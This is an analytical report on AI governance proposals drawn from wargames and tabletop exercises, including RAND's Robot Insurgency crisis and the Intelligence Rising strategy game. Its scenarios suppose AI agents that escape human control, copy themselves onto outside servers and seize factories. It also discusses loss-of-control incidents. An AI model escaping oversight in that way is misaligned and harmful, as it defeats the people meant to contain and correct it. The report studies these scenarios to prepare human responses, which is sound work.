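# Governance frameworks for transformative AI drawn from simulation exercises

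## What are these exercises, and what counts as a framework drawn from one?

Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and governments have run exercises in which people play out the arrival of very powerful AI and decide how to respond. One exercise begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Similar reports are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players play senior members of the US National Security Council and must advise the President. A week later in game time, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories.

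RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times from spring 2025, with eleven to fourteen players each time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what the players argued about and what they wished the government had prepared. A growing number of proposals for governing advanced AI draw on accounts like this one. How much weight a proposal deserves depends on the kind of exercise behind it, and loose use of the words "game" and "simulation" obscures how much these kinds differ.

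### The main terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did. Researchers reserve "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of farming or the industrial revolution. Many exercises instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Smith and colleagues acknowledge has no agreed definition. Some people define it as AI that matches humans at every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly such a system could move past human level. Exercise designers can avoid this dispute by stating what the AI in their scenario can do.

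A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people take roles, face an unfolding scenario and decide what to do. In a strategy game, rival teams play many turns and their choices change the course of events under set rules. The best-known example on AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies racing to build advanced systems. A crisis exercise is much shorter, and one group advises on an emergency whose course the organisers have fixed in advance. In the Los Angeles exercise, for example, the rogue agents appear in the second half whatever the group recommended in the first.

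Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. A facilitator can do this by judgement, or the organisers can leave it to rules or dice. Adjudication is easy to overlook, but it matters a lot for interpreting the results. Suppose a team spends little on safety research, a bad dice roll follows, and the game ends in catastrophe. The players chose to spend little, but whoever wrote the rules set the odds of catastrophe.

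### Scenarios that people read and scenarios that people play

Some of the most widely read work on AI futures involves no players. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a story about an American company that pulls ahead in the AI race. In one of its endings, the company finds that its most capable model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and shuts the model down. In a sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the company has two rivals only a month behind. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has also written AI scenarios, which it uses to test policies against several futures.

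A written scenario such as *AI 2027* records what its writers think people would do, because they make every decision in it. If it had been a game, the person playing the head of the company might have listened to the person playing the President and left the model running. In an exercise, these choices and the arguments that lead to them are the data. A written scenario can still supply the starting point for play.

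*Wargames as Data* (2023), a paper on games as a research method, compares games with computer models, which contain no human decisions, and with survey experiments, whose respondents face no consequences for their answers. Players in a game make choices and have to live with them for the rest of the session. The paper also describes a three-way trade-off between analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. For example, a stripped-down game is easier to compare across runs but less realistic.

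The consequences are still mild, because the results of a game do not directly affect the real world. RAND Europe counts this among a game's defining features, and players know it when they risk a war. Their choices also depend partly on the roles they play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites an experiment in which people who had the same information made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were acting out.

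### Where the method comes from

Military wargames date back to late 18th-century Prussia. The habit of writing out futures in detail is more recent, and people usually trace it to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND who in the 1950s worked through how a nuclear war might begin and proceed. Planners at the oil company Shell took up scenarios around 1970 and gave managers several stories about the oil market instead of a single forecast. Neither Kahn's scenarios nor Shell's required anyone to play a part.

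RAND's "Day After" method put participants inside a scenario. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, used it to examine the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. RAND then applied it to attacks on information systems. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior national security figures and representatives of the telecommunications and computer industries worked through a hypothetical crisis to build agreement on a national strategy. RAND's AI exercises derive from these but are shorter. They take two hours and players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many kinds of people. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that RAND has since run table-top exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

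A separate line of exercises began in July 2017 with the first role-play about AI. Avin and colleagues report over 30 events in the first years, with 3 to 70 participants each. In the early versions, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything over four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. The facilitator determined the results, sometimes with a random number generator. In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars.

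That should not be read as a forecast, because the organisers encouraged unlikely moves. About one action in ten was to be something the player gave only a 10% chance of happening. The organisers wanted surprises, but the resulting stories varied widely and were hard to compare. This was one reason for building a more structured version, with fixed roles and a chart of technologies. In this version, players had limited AI "talent" to assign to projects and rolled one die for each unit assigned to find out whether the research succeeded.

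Avin and colleagues base their case for role-play on conditions set out by the policy scholar Edward Parson. Role-play suits a problem when the outcome depends on several actors' interacting decisions, when nobody has a good list of the available choices, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. They add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes are likely and that the decision-makers are in conflict. Transformative AI fits all five fairly well.

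They also cite evidence that role-play can improve forecasts. In research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, both experts and novices did badly at predicting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the conflict came much closer to what the real parties had decided. This is encouraging, but the researchers could score those groups against known outcomes, which isn't possible for a game about a technology that does not yet exist.

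Organisers mostly avoid claiming that their exercises predict events. Girven, writing for RAND's AGI centre, describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, says that games cannot predict a crisis but can help explain how and why a particular outcome came about.

The activity has grown quickly. Girven reports that by October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions across nine AI scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 people in each. In the same month RAND published its first after-action report on the series, a written account of what players discussed and decided and what the organisers conclude from it. That report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs. RAND has since raised the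 count to "hundreds of immersive simulations" on the page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. These totals are large for a young field, but a finding about any one scenario may still rest on four or six sessions.

### Four kinds of policy game

Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, sorted policy games into four types in her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, based on the kind of knowledge they produce.

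A system exploration game brings together people who each understand part of a problem, and uses play to draw out how the parts connect. It can show which actors and decisions the players think matter, and where they disagree. The Los Angeles exercise, which is mostly of this kind, showed how much the players' plans depended on who had carried out the attack. But such a game describes the problem only as its players understand it. If they all misunderstand how AI agents behave, the description will contain the same mistake, and their agreement will make it look reliable.

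In an alternative conditions game, the designer changes one circumstance and checks whether people decide differently. For instance, half the groups might receive early evidence about the attacker. If those groups escalate less than the others, the designer has some grounds for thinking that early evidence restrains people. This is the closest a game comes to an experiment, and it needs many runs, comparable players and no other differences between the conditions. Few AI exercises meet these requirements. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible in an exploration but would be a problem in a controlled comparison.

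Innovation games are meant to produce new ideas. The economist Thomas Schelling argued for gaming on the grounds that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them, but other players can often supply them. A game can show that an option exists and that experienced people find it worth discussing, but not that it would work. The players' enthusiasm is weak evidence, particularly when none of them would have to pay for the idea or vote for it.

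In an evaluation game, the players try to carry out an existing plan, and the organisers judge the result against a standard they chose beforehand. The game can expose a step that nobody has the authority to take, or two agencies that each expect the other to act. The organisers learn more from a plan's failure than from its success, because a plan that works in one scenario may fail in the next, and many of the consequences in the game come from the adjudicator's assumptions.

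Real exercises mix these purposes. In RAND's, players explore when they argue about the crisis and innovate when they suggest what should exist before the next one. This is fine as long as the organisers don't explore a problem and then write as though they had evaluated a plan. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, for the defence magazine War on the Rocks, Bartels similarly warns people who commission games that broad questions tend to produce areas for further analysis, while focused ones tend to produce hypotheses. Both need more work before anyone has a tested policy.

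### Option, playbook and framework

Proposals from these exercises also differ in how complete they are. Incident reporting makes a convenient example, in an invented but ordinary form.

As a governance option, incident reporting is a single measure that requires a company running an advanced AI system to tell a government office when the system causes serious harm or escapes human control. A player can suggest this in one sentence, and several others can agree to it before they have discussed what counts as an escape.

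A playbook is a plan, written before a crisis, that sets out who does what if a given event occurs. Suppose a caller reports that AI agents have copied themselves onto servers outside the company that built them. The playbook would name who takes the call, gets the activity logs from the company, asks the cloud provider to isolate the affected machines and warns the electricity operators. It would also name who has the authority to disconnect a data centre that a hospital depends on. RAND distinguishes a playbook from a capability, which is something the government needs to have, such as a team that can make sense of the logs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) treats playbooks as ways of using capabilities to address the problems that players identified.

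A governance framework is a set of options that work together, with stated actors, triggers, powers and means of enforcement. For incident reporting, this means a law or agreement that names the companies it binds, defines the events they must report, lets the responsible office demand evidence and penalises failure to report. Even the trigger is hard to define. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that could be catastrophic. This is a reasonable definition for analysts, but an engineer on shift would need one she could apply while the incident was happening. Reporting also depends on other options, such as inspections, because a company that expects punishment for an incident has a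 reason to hide it.

By this standard, the main takeaways from the Los Angeles exercise do not amount to a framework. Players asked for faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, and for sturdier infrastructure with backups, but these are options. They also asked for a playbook for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, but believed the United States had not yet done the thinking needed to write one.

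### Why a failure does not prove its remedy

One session can produce both a pitfall and a remedy because players run into a difficulty and then say what would have helped. The players thought the Los Angeles attack would be an act of war if China was behind it, and would call for an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, so the pitfall is committing to one course before anyone knows the culprit. Participants in all four runs proposed that the government invest in faster attribution, meaning establishing who carried out an attack. They also listed some no-regret actions, which they would take whichever explanation proved true, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

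The evidence for the pitfall is much better than the evidence for the remedy. The organisers watched four different groups struggle with the same dilemma, but none of the groups had a fast attribution team. Such a team might have identified the AI agents within hours, or it might have confidently and wrongly blamed China, leaving the players worse off than they were with no clear answer.

Running the scenario again with the team added would not test how fast or accurate the team is, because the organisers would have to decide that themselves. If they wrote that the team names the right culprit in six hours, the players would do better because of that assumption. A rerun could still show whether players believe the team's finding and change course because of it, since games are good for studying how people respond. Schwabe (1994) drew a similar distinction in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*,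 writing that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game yields understanding. An article on follow-up analysis in War on the Rocks argues that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. A game also cannot establish whether analysts can trace an AI-run attack in six hours, which would take a technical trial with real analysts and real network data.

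## How does a strategy game show where AI governance fails?

RAND wrote the crisis for the Los Angeles exercise in advance, but in Intelligence Rising the players cause most of the trouble themselves. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies over ten to fourteen years of AI development, and the ending depends on how their plans interact. If the ending is bad, an observer can trace it back through decisions that made sense to the teams that made them, which is the main thing a strategy game can add to a debate about governance. The rules also push players in particular directions, so it takes some care to tell whether a result reflects how people behave or how the game is designed.

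### The rules

In *Intelligence Rising*, one team plays the United States and another plays China. The other two play companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each turn covers two years and a session takes about four hours, according to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, says his team has spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work".

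Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe the rules in detail. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft power (influence over others), hard power (military force) and cyber power (the ability to break into computer systems and to keep others out). Teams spend these resources on actions, which in turn raise or lower the resources they have.

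Each turn, a team gets two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. A policy action can be anything the players can put into words, from a subsidy to an invasion. A government that uses both actions on Taiwan has none left that turn for regulating AI. Research capacity represents researchers, data and computing power combined, and players put a lot of effort into getting more of it.

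The projects sit on a technology tree, a chart on which each advance opens up the next. The version used in the study has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Both lead towards radically transformative AI at the fourth and highest level. This can be either an AGI, which in the game means a system that pursues its own goals, or a wide set of AI services.

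Teams can keep an action or a research project secret, and the facilitator then settles it with them privately. Each team has victory conditions, but under some conditions everybody loses. New AI products bring "concerns", which are harmful side effects such as unemployment, and players can spend actions on reducing them. A score out of ten tracks global stability. The United States holds an election every two turns, and the facilitator decides the result by rolling a die after considering factors such as the economy and civil unrest. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another roll determines whether the system is safe.

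### One turn

The following turn is invented, but nearly all the moves come from examples that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give.

In the third turn, the story reaches its fifth year. The facilitator reports that a new product from Alphabet has automated much office work and that unemployment is now a concern. When the teams negotiate, the American players ask Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons and offer to fund its other research in return. The Chinese players have moved their chairs to Tencent's table, and the two teams plan together.

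Next, every team commits to its moves without seeing anyone else's. The United States offers more visas to AI researchers and passes a law against disinformation. China openly invests in chip factories and secretly sends hackers into Alphabet's network. Tencent runs recruitment drives through its video games. Alphabet opens research centres in Africa, announces a joint safety programme with the US government, and quietly puts most of its research capacity into reaching the next level of the tree.

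The facilitator resolves all this at once. China's cyber power is higher than Alphabet's and its dice roll succeeds, so the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players that they now have a copy of Alphabet's research, and doesn't tell Alphabet's players. No team has spent an action on unemployment, and global stability drops by a point.

No team wanted that last result. The American players had two actions and used them on a shortage and a threat that both seemed real. Alphabet thinks it kept its lead. If surveyed, these players would probably all have said that governments should prepare for unemployment caused by AI. The game makes them weigh that opinion against other things they want, and it also shows what happens when four teams each leave the problem to somebody else.

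### How the facilitators drew up their findings

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Three people ran the games, sometimes jointly. Shahar Avin helped run 20, James Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and agreements, by prominence. Facilitators did this for 17 games (40%). About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client.

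Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, led the three facilitators through the analysis. They first agreed on three questions, one of which was about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviours. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator then wrote a list of answers alone, and they met to sort the answers into named clusters on a shared online board. They ended up with twelve clusters for the question about recurring behaviour.

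Writing the lists separately was sensible because it kept the first person to speak from setting the agenda. But the three lists still weren't independent, since the facilitators had been sharing lessons for years to improve the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give few numbers, usually saying only that something happened in "most games", "quite a few games" or "a few games". They don't report how the eleven themes ranked in the 17 games with forms, which would have been a useful check on their memories.

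The twelve patterns are best read as the considered impressions of three people with unusual experience. Such impressions are useful even without statistics, like an experienced emergency doctor's account of how certain accidents tend to unfold. But they don't justify turning "often" into a probability.

### Racing, secrecy and theft

When research is public, the companies almost always end up racing. Each can see how close the other is, so they recruit from each other and favour projects that will speed up later research. In most games, states join in by backing a company with money, contracts or a partnership. In a large minority, the two states end up racing each other directly, which usually requires them to take control of companies because the companies have the better researchers.

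Company teams spend a fair amount of time persuading both governments that AI safety matters, but they put most of their own research capacity into more capable systems. As they get close to radically transformative AI, they hurry to fill in the missing safety research or try to get governments to pay for it. They have little incentive to do this research earlier, because it helps everyone while the company that does it falls behind. Outright deceit is also common, and American companies are the most likely to act behind their government's back. In quite a few games, they agree to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, sometimes in secret.

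In the game, secrecy mostly leads to theft, although it might seem to offer a way out of the race because rivals can't react to progress they don't know about. Governments use cyber power for espionage from the early turns, and sometimes add older methods such as bribing a rival's employees. The facilitators list the theft of research methods and model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned, among the most common events in all their games. Late in the game, one side often leads in research while the other leads in cyber power. A laboratory and its government can pool their defences against an expected attack, but the attack may still succeed on a dice roll.

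A successful theft erases a lead in a single move. Suppose a company is two years ahead and plans to use that time for safety testing. If a rival copies its system, the company loses that lead, and the rival may not have the safety research meant to accompany the system. Players who had neglected security were often stunned to discover this in the last turn. A governance plan that relies on a responsible leader taking its time therefore also relies on that leader's security.

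### Attacks by the runner-up

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacks the leader to stop it from deploying. The players reason that whoever deploys first may gain an irreversible advantage, and that the leader's values will then govern everyone else. The attack can come even when the leader has been careful about safety, but a leader who neglects safety gives the other side another reason to attack. The facilitators see this most with China when the race has narrowed to two American companies that are cutting corners.

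Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improves a game's outcome. It destroys data centres, causes the loss of skilled researchers and safety work, and encourages the survivors to deploy AI hastily. A few games have included nuclear weapons. The facilitators also noticed that building up armies can be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public view and players feel that hacking breaks fewer norms than shooting.

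Taiwan comes up often because it makes so many of the advanced chips that AI depends on. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against the island mainly for computing power and seized the factories of TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. This set the American companies back a long way but didn't stop them, and it left everyone more suspicious. The study describes Taiwan as important but rarely decisive. The pattern is relevant to anyone who hopes to slow AI by restricting the supply of chips, although the facilitator decides how much a blockade slows research in the game.

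### Late policy and changing presidents

Government teams tend to deal with the problem that has just appeared. While a company works to automate much of the economy, some government players are still focused on misinformation or data protection. Others want to regulate but can't think of a rule that would make a difference. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed concerns and hostile moves between the United States and China.

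Governments in the game sometimes take strong safety measures in the first turns, but then their attention moves elsewhere and later measures serve other goals. Players also tend to overlook how much an early choice limits later ones. A state that lets companies grow for three turns may have less research capacity and ready cash than they do by the fourth, which makes them hard to regulate.

In the turn before a US presidential election, the US team may spend its actions on winning it. Afterwards, a new president may abandon the previous president's promises, and other countries stop relying on American commitments. The facilitators found this most disruptive when power passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was happening in reality.

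This is one of the weaker findings because the size of the disruption depended on how the players chose to portray the new president. The facilitators concede that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The result reflects what these players expected a Republican president to do. The facilitators also describe China as the steadier of the two governments in most games, but the rules favored that outcome because China's team never faces an election roll.

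### Why no team waited

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly asked a team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to delay. No team in the 43 games chose to delay over imminent safety concerns, even though many of the players knew about the risks and had argued for safety earlier in the session. Players were not against waiting in principle, since some games included a pause at an earlier stage of development.

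The finding is striking, but its strength is hard to judge. A few games end before anyone reaches the top of the tree, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many teams faced the choice. The choice also comes at the end of a four-hour session, when players want to know how the story turns out and a failed roll does them no harm. A real chief executive would have to live with the outcome, but would also have investors and years of work behind the system, which push towards deployment much harder than a victory condition in a game does.

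Rivals make waiting even less attractive. According to the study, more than one team often reaches radically transformative AI in the final turn. Each of them then makes its own safety roll, and the game ends badly if any of the systems proves unsafe. Each additional deployer therefore adds risk, as a simple calculation shows. Its probabilities are illustrative and do not come from the game.

Suppose each deployer releases one system, which has a probability *p* of being safe, independently of the others. With *n* deployers, the probability that all the systems are safe is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.8, that probability is 80% with one deployer, 64% with two and about 51% with three, even though no deployer in the larger groups is more reckless than the single one. For three deployers to get back to 80% overall, each system would need to be about 93% likely to be safe.

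Suppose one of the three waits and does enough extra work to raise its own figure from 0.8 to 0.95. If it were alone, the world's chances would improve by 15 percentage points. With two rivals who deploy anyway, the world's chances rise from 51.2% to 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 60.8%, a gain of 9.6 points. The careful team takes on all of the delay and extra work, and it may lose the race too. I doubt many players did this calculation, but it gives them a reason to behave as they did.

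The 51.2% figure depends on the strong assumption that the three systems fail independently. If all three developers used the same safety methods, or if two of them were running copies of a system stolen from the third, their systems would probably succeed or fail together. The chance that all three are safe would be 80% if they always shared the same fate and 40% if their failures never coincided, and nobody knows where real systems would lie between these limits. The game's separate rolls leave little room for shared flaws. The game also treats one unsafe system as enough to ruin the outcome, whereas in reality the safe systems might help contain the unsafe one.

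### What the rules build in

Every pattern in the study comes partly from the game's rules and partly from its players, in proportions that vary. The table divides up the main patterns, partly by judgement, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rules related to most patterns but do not measure the effects of those rules.

| Pattern | What the rules contribute | What the players contribute |
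|---|---|---|
| Companies race | Fast progress and a separate victory condition for each team | Poaching staff and leaving safety research until late |
| Rivals steal research | Secret moves, and technologies that add to cyber power | Choosing theft, and neglecting defence |
| The runner-up attacks | Deployment can decide the game | Judging that war is better than losing |
| Policy comes late | New products cause harm unless someone acts, and teams have two actions a turn | Using those actions on yesterday's problem |
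| American policy swings | An election every two turns, with none for China | How the new president behaves |
| States and companies form national blocs | Each company team has a home government | Chinese teams planning as one without any instruction to do so |
| Several systems end in disaster | A separate roll for each, with one failure enough | Refusing to delay |

Fast progress is the most obvious result that the rules may have built in. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they themselves expected, so that players would feel how quickly things might move and the story would end while the world's politics were still familiar. Avin and colleagues acknowledged this bias in 2020 and said they pointed it out in every debrief. By 2025 the designers thought the game's pace had been closer to reality than their own forecasts. This answers part of the objection, but the pace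 of government matters just as much, and it also comes from the rules. The designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments took the initiative, so it is hardly a discovery that companies raced ahead in play.

The players' response can count as evidence. The cycle of new product and new harm repeats several times in a game, and government teams still tend to fall behind after they have seen it happen. Whether real governments would do any better depends partly on what the limit of two actions in two years represents. If it represents everything a government can do, it is far too low, because hundreds of officials can work on hundreds of problems at once. It is much more reasonable if it represents a president's attention. I think the second reading is fairer to the designers, who meant attention to be scarce, but it also means that the game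 reveals little about what a competent agency could do without the president's attention.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflected recent research on how to govern advanced AI. The study excludes games that used it, which keeps the rules consistent across the 43 games. Comparing games with and without the tree might have shown whether government teams fall behind because they lack ideas or because they have other priorities. Preparing policies in advance would help a lot in the first case, but the policies would go unused in the second.

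Victory conditions raise a similar problem. States can win by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power, so a team that builds up its hackers may only be trying to win the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain tends to be another's loss even though no rule requires it. This doubt applies especially to the attacks by runners-up, because a player who has spent four hours trying to win has little reason to accept defeat peacefully. To test this, the designers could give half of the groups a shared goal and see whether the attacks continue. The study includes no such comparison, which Bartels would call an alternative conditions game.

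The designers want players to feel that nobody can be certain about a system this powerful, so the facilitator typically asks for a safety roll even when all the parties have kept an agreement to go slowly until they are highly confident in the system's safety. The designers may well be right, but because the game builds in their belief, a catastrophe in the final turn is not evidence of how likely one is. The odds also depend on the facilitator, and facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged the safety of an advanced system.

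Some results depend on the facilitator's view of politics. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator makes it pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. These checks seem realistic, but the study then reports that complete nationalisation is easier in China than in the West, and much of that difference existed before the players made any choices.

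The game also represents few kinds of actors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small start-ups have produced much of the most innovative AI, but the game focuses on very large companies and treats start-ups as outside shocks. They tried other teams in the early free-form games and found that those without advanced research, or the authority to govern it, had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. That is a reason to leave them out of a four-hour game, but a poor reason to leave them out of a governance framework, because insurers, courts and smaller states may do most of their work outside the moments that a game dramatises.

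### Designers, facilitators and authors

The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, supplied the study's evidence and wrote up the results. They acknowledge this, and also that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They therefore decided what could happen in the game and much of what did. Someone who believes that races end in war is more likely to rule that a tense naval encounter escalates, and later to remember the game as one in which a race ended in war. This bias could have affected all 43 games without any dishonesty.

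The game's purpose supports the same conclusion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class it primarily as a teaching exercise, and one of its two stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. CSER says one of the game's functions is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. A flight simulator that trains pilots for engine failure will produce many engine failures, but it can still show how pilots react to them. Similarly, the study is most convincing where it sticks to how players react.

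Several of these weaknesses have inexpensive remedies. Other teams could run their own games with the same rules, as the facilitators would like them to. Researchers who had no part in the design could code recordings of the sessions without knowing which patterns to expect. A second facilitator could rule on the same moves independently, which would show how much an outcome depends on who facilitates.

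There is less evidence about how the game affects its players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have the impression that players can change their beliefs considerably and that many leave with more humility about strategic plans. They promise a more rigorous study, based on surveys and interviews, "in due course". According to CSER's page, the organisers survey players before and after a game, and papers on the results will appear shortly.

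No such evaluation seems to have come out by October 2026. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages the game, presented a different simulation in June 2026 with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a role-play about the next five years of AI in science. The missing surveys would help settle whether Intelligence Rising changes what officials and engineers believe. They would be less useful for judging the twelve patterns, because players can thoroughly learn a lesson that is only an artefact of the rules.

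## Which agreements and institutions have the strategy games favoured?

After 43 games of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They favour several ways to achieve it, including treaties in which rival states guarantee each other's autonomy. They also favour changes within countries, such as government offices with enough technical staff to understand what AI companies are building. Most of these are options that would need much more detail to become a framework.

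Players in the games studied had to invent their own agreements. The policy tree that the designers added in 2023 may have offered ready-made ones, but the study excludes the games that used it, and the designers do not seem to have published its contents. Any treaty in the studied games was therefore one that a team devised and persuaded its rivals to accept, which is decent evidence that people in a race find the idea attractive but weak evidence that it would work.

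| Arrangement | Who acts | What it requires | Failure it answers | How it broke in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy treaty | Rival governments | A promise that the leader in AI will not use it to dominate the others | The runner-up attacks the leader | Parties defected in secret, and new American presidents dropped old promises |
| Verification | Governments, with access to companies | Ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden work | Secret research | Some parties cheated anyway |
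| Early pause | The leading developers | Stopping below the top level of AI to check safety | Companies leave safety work until the end | No team waited again before deployment |
| Shared safety research | Companies, often with public money | Pooling methods and the cost of finding them | Each company leaves the work to the others | Companies kept their own research capacity for more capable systems |
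| Public–private partnership or nationalisation | A government and its companies | Public influence over the research, or ownership of it | Companies act behind their government's back | States used their control to race each other |
| Technical offices | Governments | Staff who can see what is coming and draft rules for it | Policy arrives late | Leaders spent their actions on other things |

### How the game handles cheating

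When teams have an agreement, the facilitator runs a defection check, in which each party decides in secret whether to keep to the terms, so nobody can wait to see what the others do. Stronger verification makes cheating harder. Only a few games had an agreement, and defections were common in those.

One player has described having to give up cyber points for monitoring Tencent in order to win American support. Once the deal was done, the player tried to pursue the points anyway, hoping for a decisive advantage, which is a fairly ordinary kind of bad faith.

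The study gives no count of the defections, and a facilitator who asks every party whether it wants to cheat may get more cheating than would otherwise occur. But the check does make players think about something that a discussion of treaties can easily skip, which is whether keeping the agreement is in each party's interest. A party that cares only about its own expected result will comply if

*q × L > G*

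where *q* is the probability that the others detect cheating, *L* is the penalty if they do, and *G* is the gain from cheating. This simple version assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught.

Suppose a treaty bans training AI systems above a certain size. Breaking the ban would bring one state a gain worth 10, but if caught it would lose access to imported chips, a loss worth 40. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the training, the expected penalty is 20 and the state does better by complying. If they have only a 20% chance, the expected penalty is 8 and the state does better by cheating. Complying is the better choice when the chance of detection is above 25%.

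Inspectors who could not enforce a ban on a quick project can also enforce a ban on a slow one, because they have more turns in which to detect it. If they have a 20% chance of detecting a project in each turn, and the turns are independent, their chance of catching a three-turn project is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

If the gain from cheating rises to 60, even certain detection is not enough to deter it, because the penalty is still only 40. Better inspections would not make such a treaty any safer to sign. Negotiators would need to increase the penalty or reduce the gain from cheating.

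### Guaranteeing a rival's autonomy

An autonomy guarantee is a promise by the leading country to leave the other country's government and territory alone. It is meant to lower the stakes of the race. The runner-up in Intelligence Rising attacks because it expects the winner to impose its values on everyone else. If the promise were credible, coming second would be bearable, and the runner-up would have less reason to start a war or to cheat on other agreements out of fear.

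The promise is hard to rely on because the leader would have to keep it when it is most powerful. If a state breaks an ordinary arms treaty, the other side can usually build weapons of its own, but a state that has fallen far behind in AI may be unable to respond in kind. The promise would need backing that the leader could not easily withdraw, such as joint control of the most important data centres, and the leader would have to accept this while it still had a reason to bargain.

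The game's rules make it harder for a state to promise not to dominate its rivals. In one version, a team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, so making this promise may mean giving up one way to win. Real governments don't have victory conditions, but some of their officials would see a lasting lead as much like a win.

A guarantee would also have to cover what happens after the technology arrives, because a country can lose its autonomy without an invasion, for example if its banks and ministries come to depend on a rival's AI. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how the development and deployment of AGI affect relations between states. Players act as national leaders who must bring AGI into their own societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The game explores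 such pressures but doesn't test whether a particular treaty would relieve them.

### Why early pauses helped and nobody paused at the end

In Intelligence Rising, early pauses by developers to check that their systems were safe often improved outcomes, yet no team held back when it came to deployment.

The compliance condition explains a good part of this. A team that cheats early in the game gains a modest lead and needs several more turns to make it decisive, so its rivals have time to find out and can still punish it. The gain from cheating is larger at deployment, when it may decide the whole game. Detection is also less likely because the forbidden step takes one turn, and the penalty is smaller because nobody can easily punish a team that controls a radically transformative AI.

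Rivals can also pause together if the pause comes early. A team that is asked to delay at the end is about to deploy, and if it agrees, it may be the only one waiting.

The games offer no comparison between early and late pauses, because nobody tried a late one. It is also uncertain how much the early pauses achieved. Teams that agree on a pause are probably more cooperative than most, so they might have done better than other teams even without it. The facilitator also judges how much the extra time has improved safety. To separate these effects, the organisers could impose an early pause on a randomly chosen half of the groups and let the rest play as usual.

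The practical lesson is to settle the terms of deployment early, while delay still does little harm. An agreement could bar each party from releasing a system at the top level until experts from the other side have examined its safety tests. Leaving this until an emergency is risky, since RAND found in its European exercises that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention parties that kept an agreement to go slowly until they were highly confident in a system's safety. Such agreements can therefore hold, although the defections suggest that many would not.

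### A pause when someone plays the AI

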